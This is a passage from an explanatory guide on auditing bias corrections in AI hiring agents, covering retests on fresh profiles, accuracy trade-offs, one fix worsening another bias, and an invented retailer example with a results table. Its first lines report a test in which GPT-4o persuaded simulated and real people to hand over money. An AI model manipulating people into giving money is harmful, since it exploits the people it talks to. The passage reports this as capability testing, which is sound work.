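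Researchers need to test such a lesson on real people. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o got money from a simulated person in up to 57% of attempts at the second task, but it succeeded with only 32.4% of the people who had watched the video.

### What to check after a correction

The auditor should repeat the original test on profiles that nobody used to develop the correction. If a team tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that small gap is probably partly luck. The auditor should test both the old and corrected versions on the new profiles, because otherwise a difference between two sets of profiles could look like an improvement. The test also needs to use the employer's real prompt, job advertisement and cut-off, since Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after adding realistic detail.

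A correction can close the gap between groups but make the agent less accurate. For example, an agent that accepts everyone has no gap but is useless. The auditor should compare the agent before and after the correction on applications with a trustworthy answer, and count qualified people rejected and unqualified people accepted separately. For a lesson about persuasion, the auditor should check whether users still accept good advice.

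Correcting one bias can introduce or worsen another. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found that post-training shifted models' internal treatment of disability in the opposite direction from race and gender. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four corrections, including prompts and internal edits, to ten models. Each time, they targeted one kind of bias, then measured bias related to gender, race, religion and profession. Reducing the targeted bias often made another worse or made the model less coherent.

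Their test asks whether a model prefers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or an irrelevant continuation of a text. If L is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the combined score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a correction brings S to a balanced 50 but lowers L to 70, the score falls to 70. Chand and colleagues tested small, old models, used only 78 items for religion, and included no hiring decisions. Their results therefore give a good reason to check other groups, but not an estimate of how often a hiring correction will harm them.

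### An invented before-and-after example

Suppose an audit finds that a retailer's screening agent favours women, and the supplier edits the model to remove gender. The retailer decides in advance to accept the correction only if any remaining gap is below 1.5 percentage points and accuracy falls by no more than two points. These numbers are invented.

The check runs both versions of the agent on 4,000 new matched pairs. The old agent accepts only the woman in 320 pairs and only the man in 120, a gap of (320 − 120)/4,000, or 5.0 percentage points. The corrected agent accepts only the woman in 150 pairs and only the man in 130, a gap of 0.5 points. The 90% confidence interval for this smaller gap runs from −0.2 to 1.2 points, so the correction passes the original test.

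The retailer then runs 4,000 pairs that differ only in a stated disability, and tests both versions on 1,000 past applications. Experienced recruiters judged half of these applicants qualified.

| Measure (invented) | Old agent | Corrected agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of women | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | Pass |
| Gap against disabled applicants | 1.0 point | 4.0 points | Fail |
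| Qualified applicants accepted | 400 of 500 | 425 of 500 | – |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 100 of 500 | 175 of 500 | – |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 75% | Fail |

The corrected agent accepted only the applicant without a disability in 260 pairs and only the applicant with a disability in 100. The 90% confidence interval for the resulting gap runs from 3.2 to 4.8 points, well above the limit. The four-fifths rule would not flag this harm, because acceptance rates of 60% and 56% give a ratio of 0.93, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

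The corrected agent finds more of the qualified applicants by accepting 60% of all applicants instead of 50%, but most of the extra people it accepts are unqualified. The retailer should reject this version and ask the supplier for another. Once the supplier has seen these results, the next version will need to be tested on a new set of profiles.
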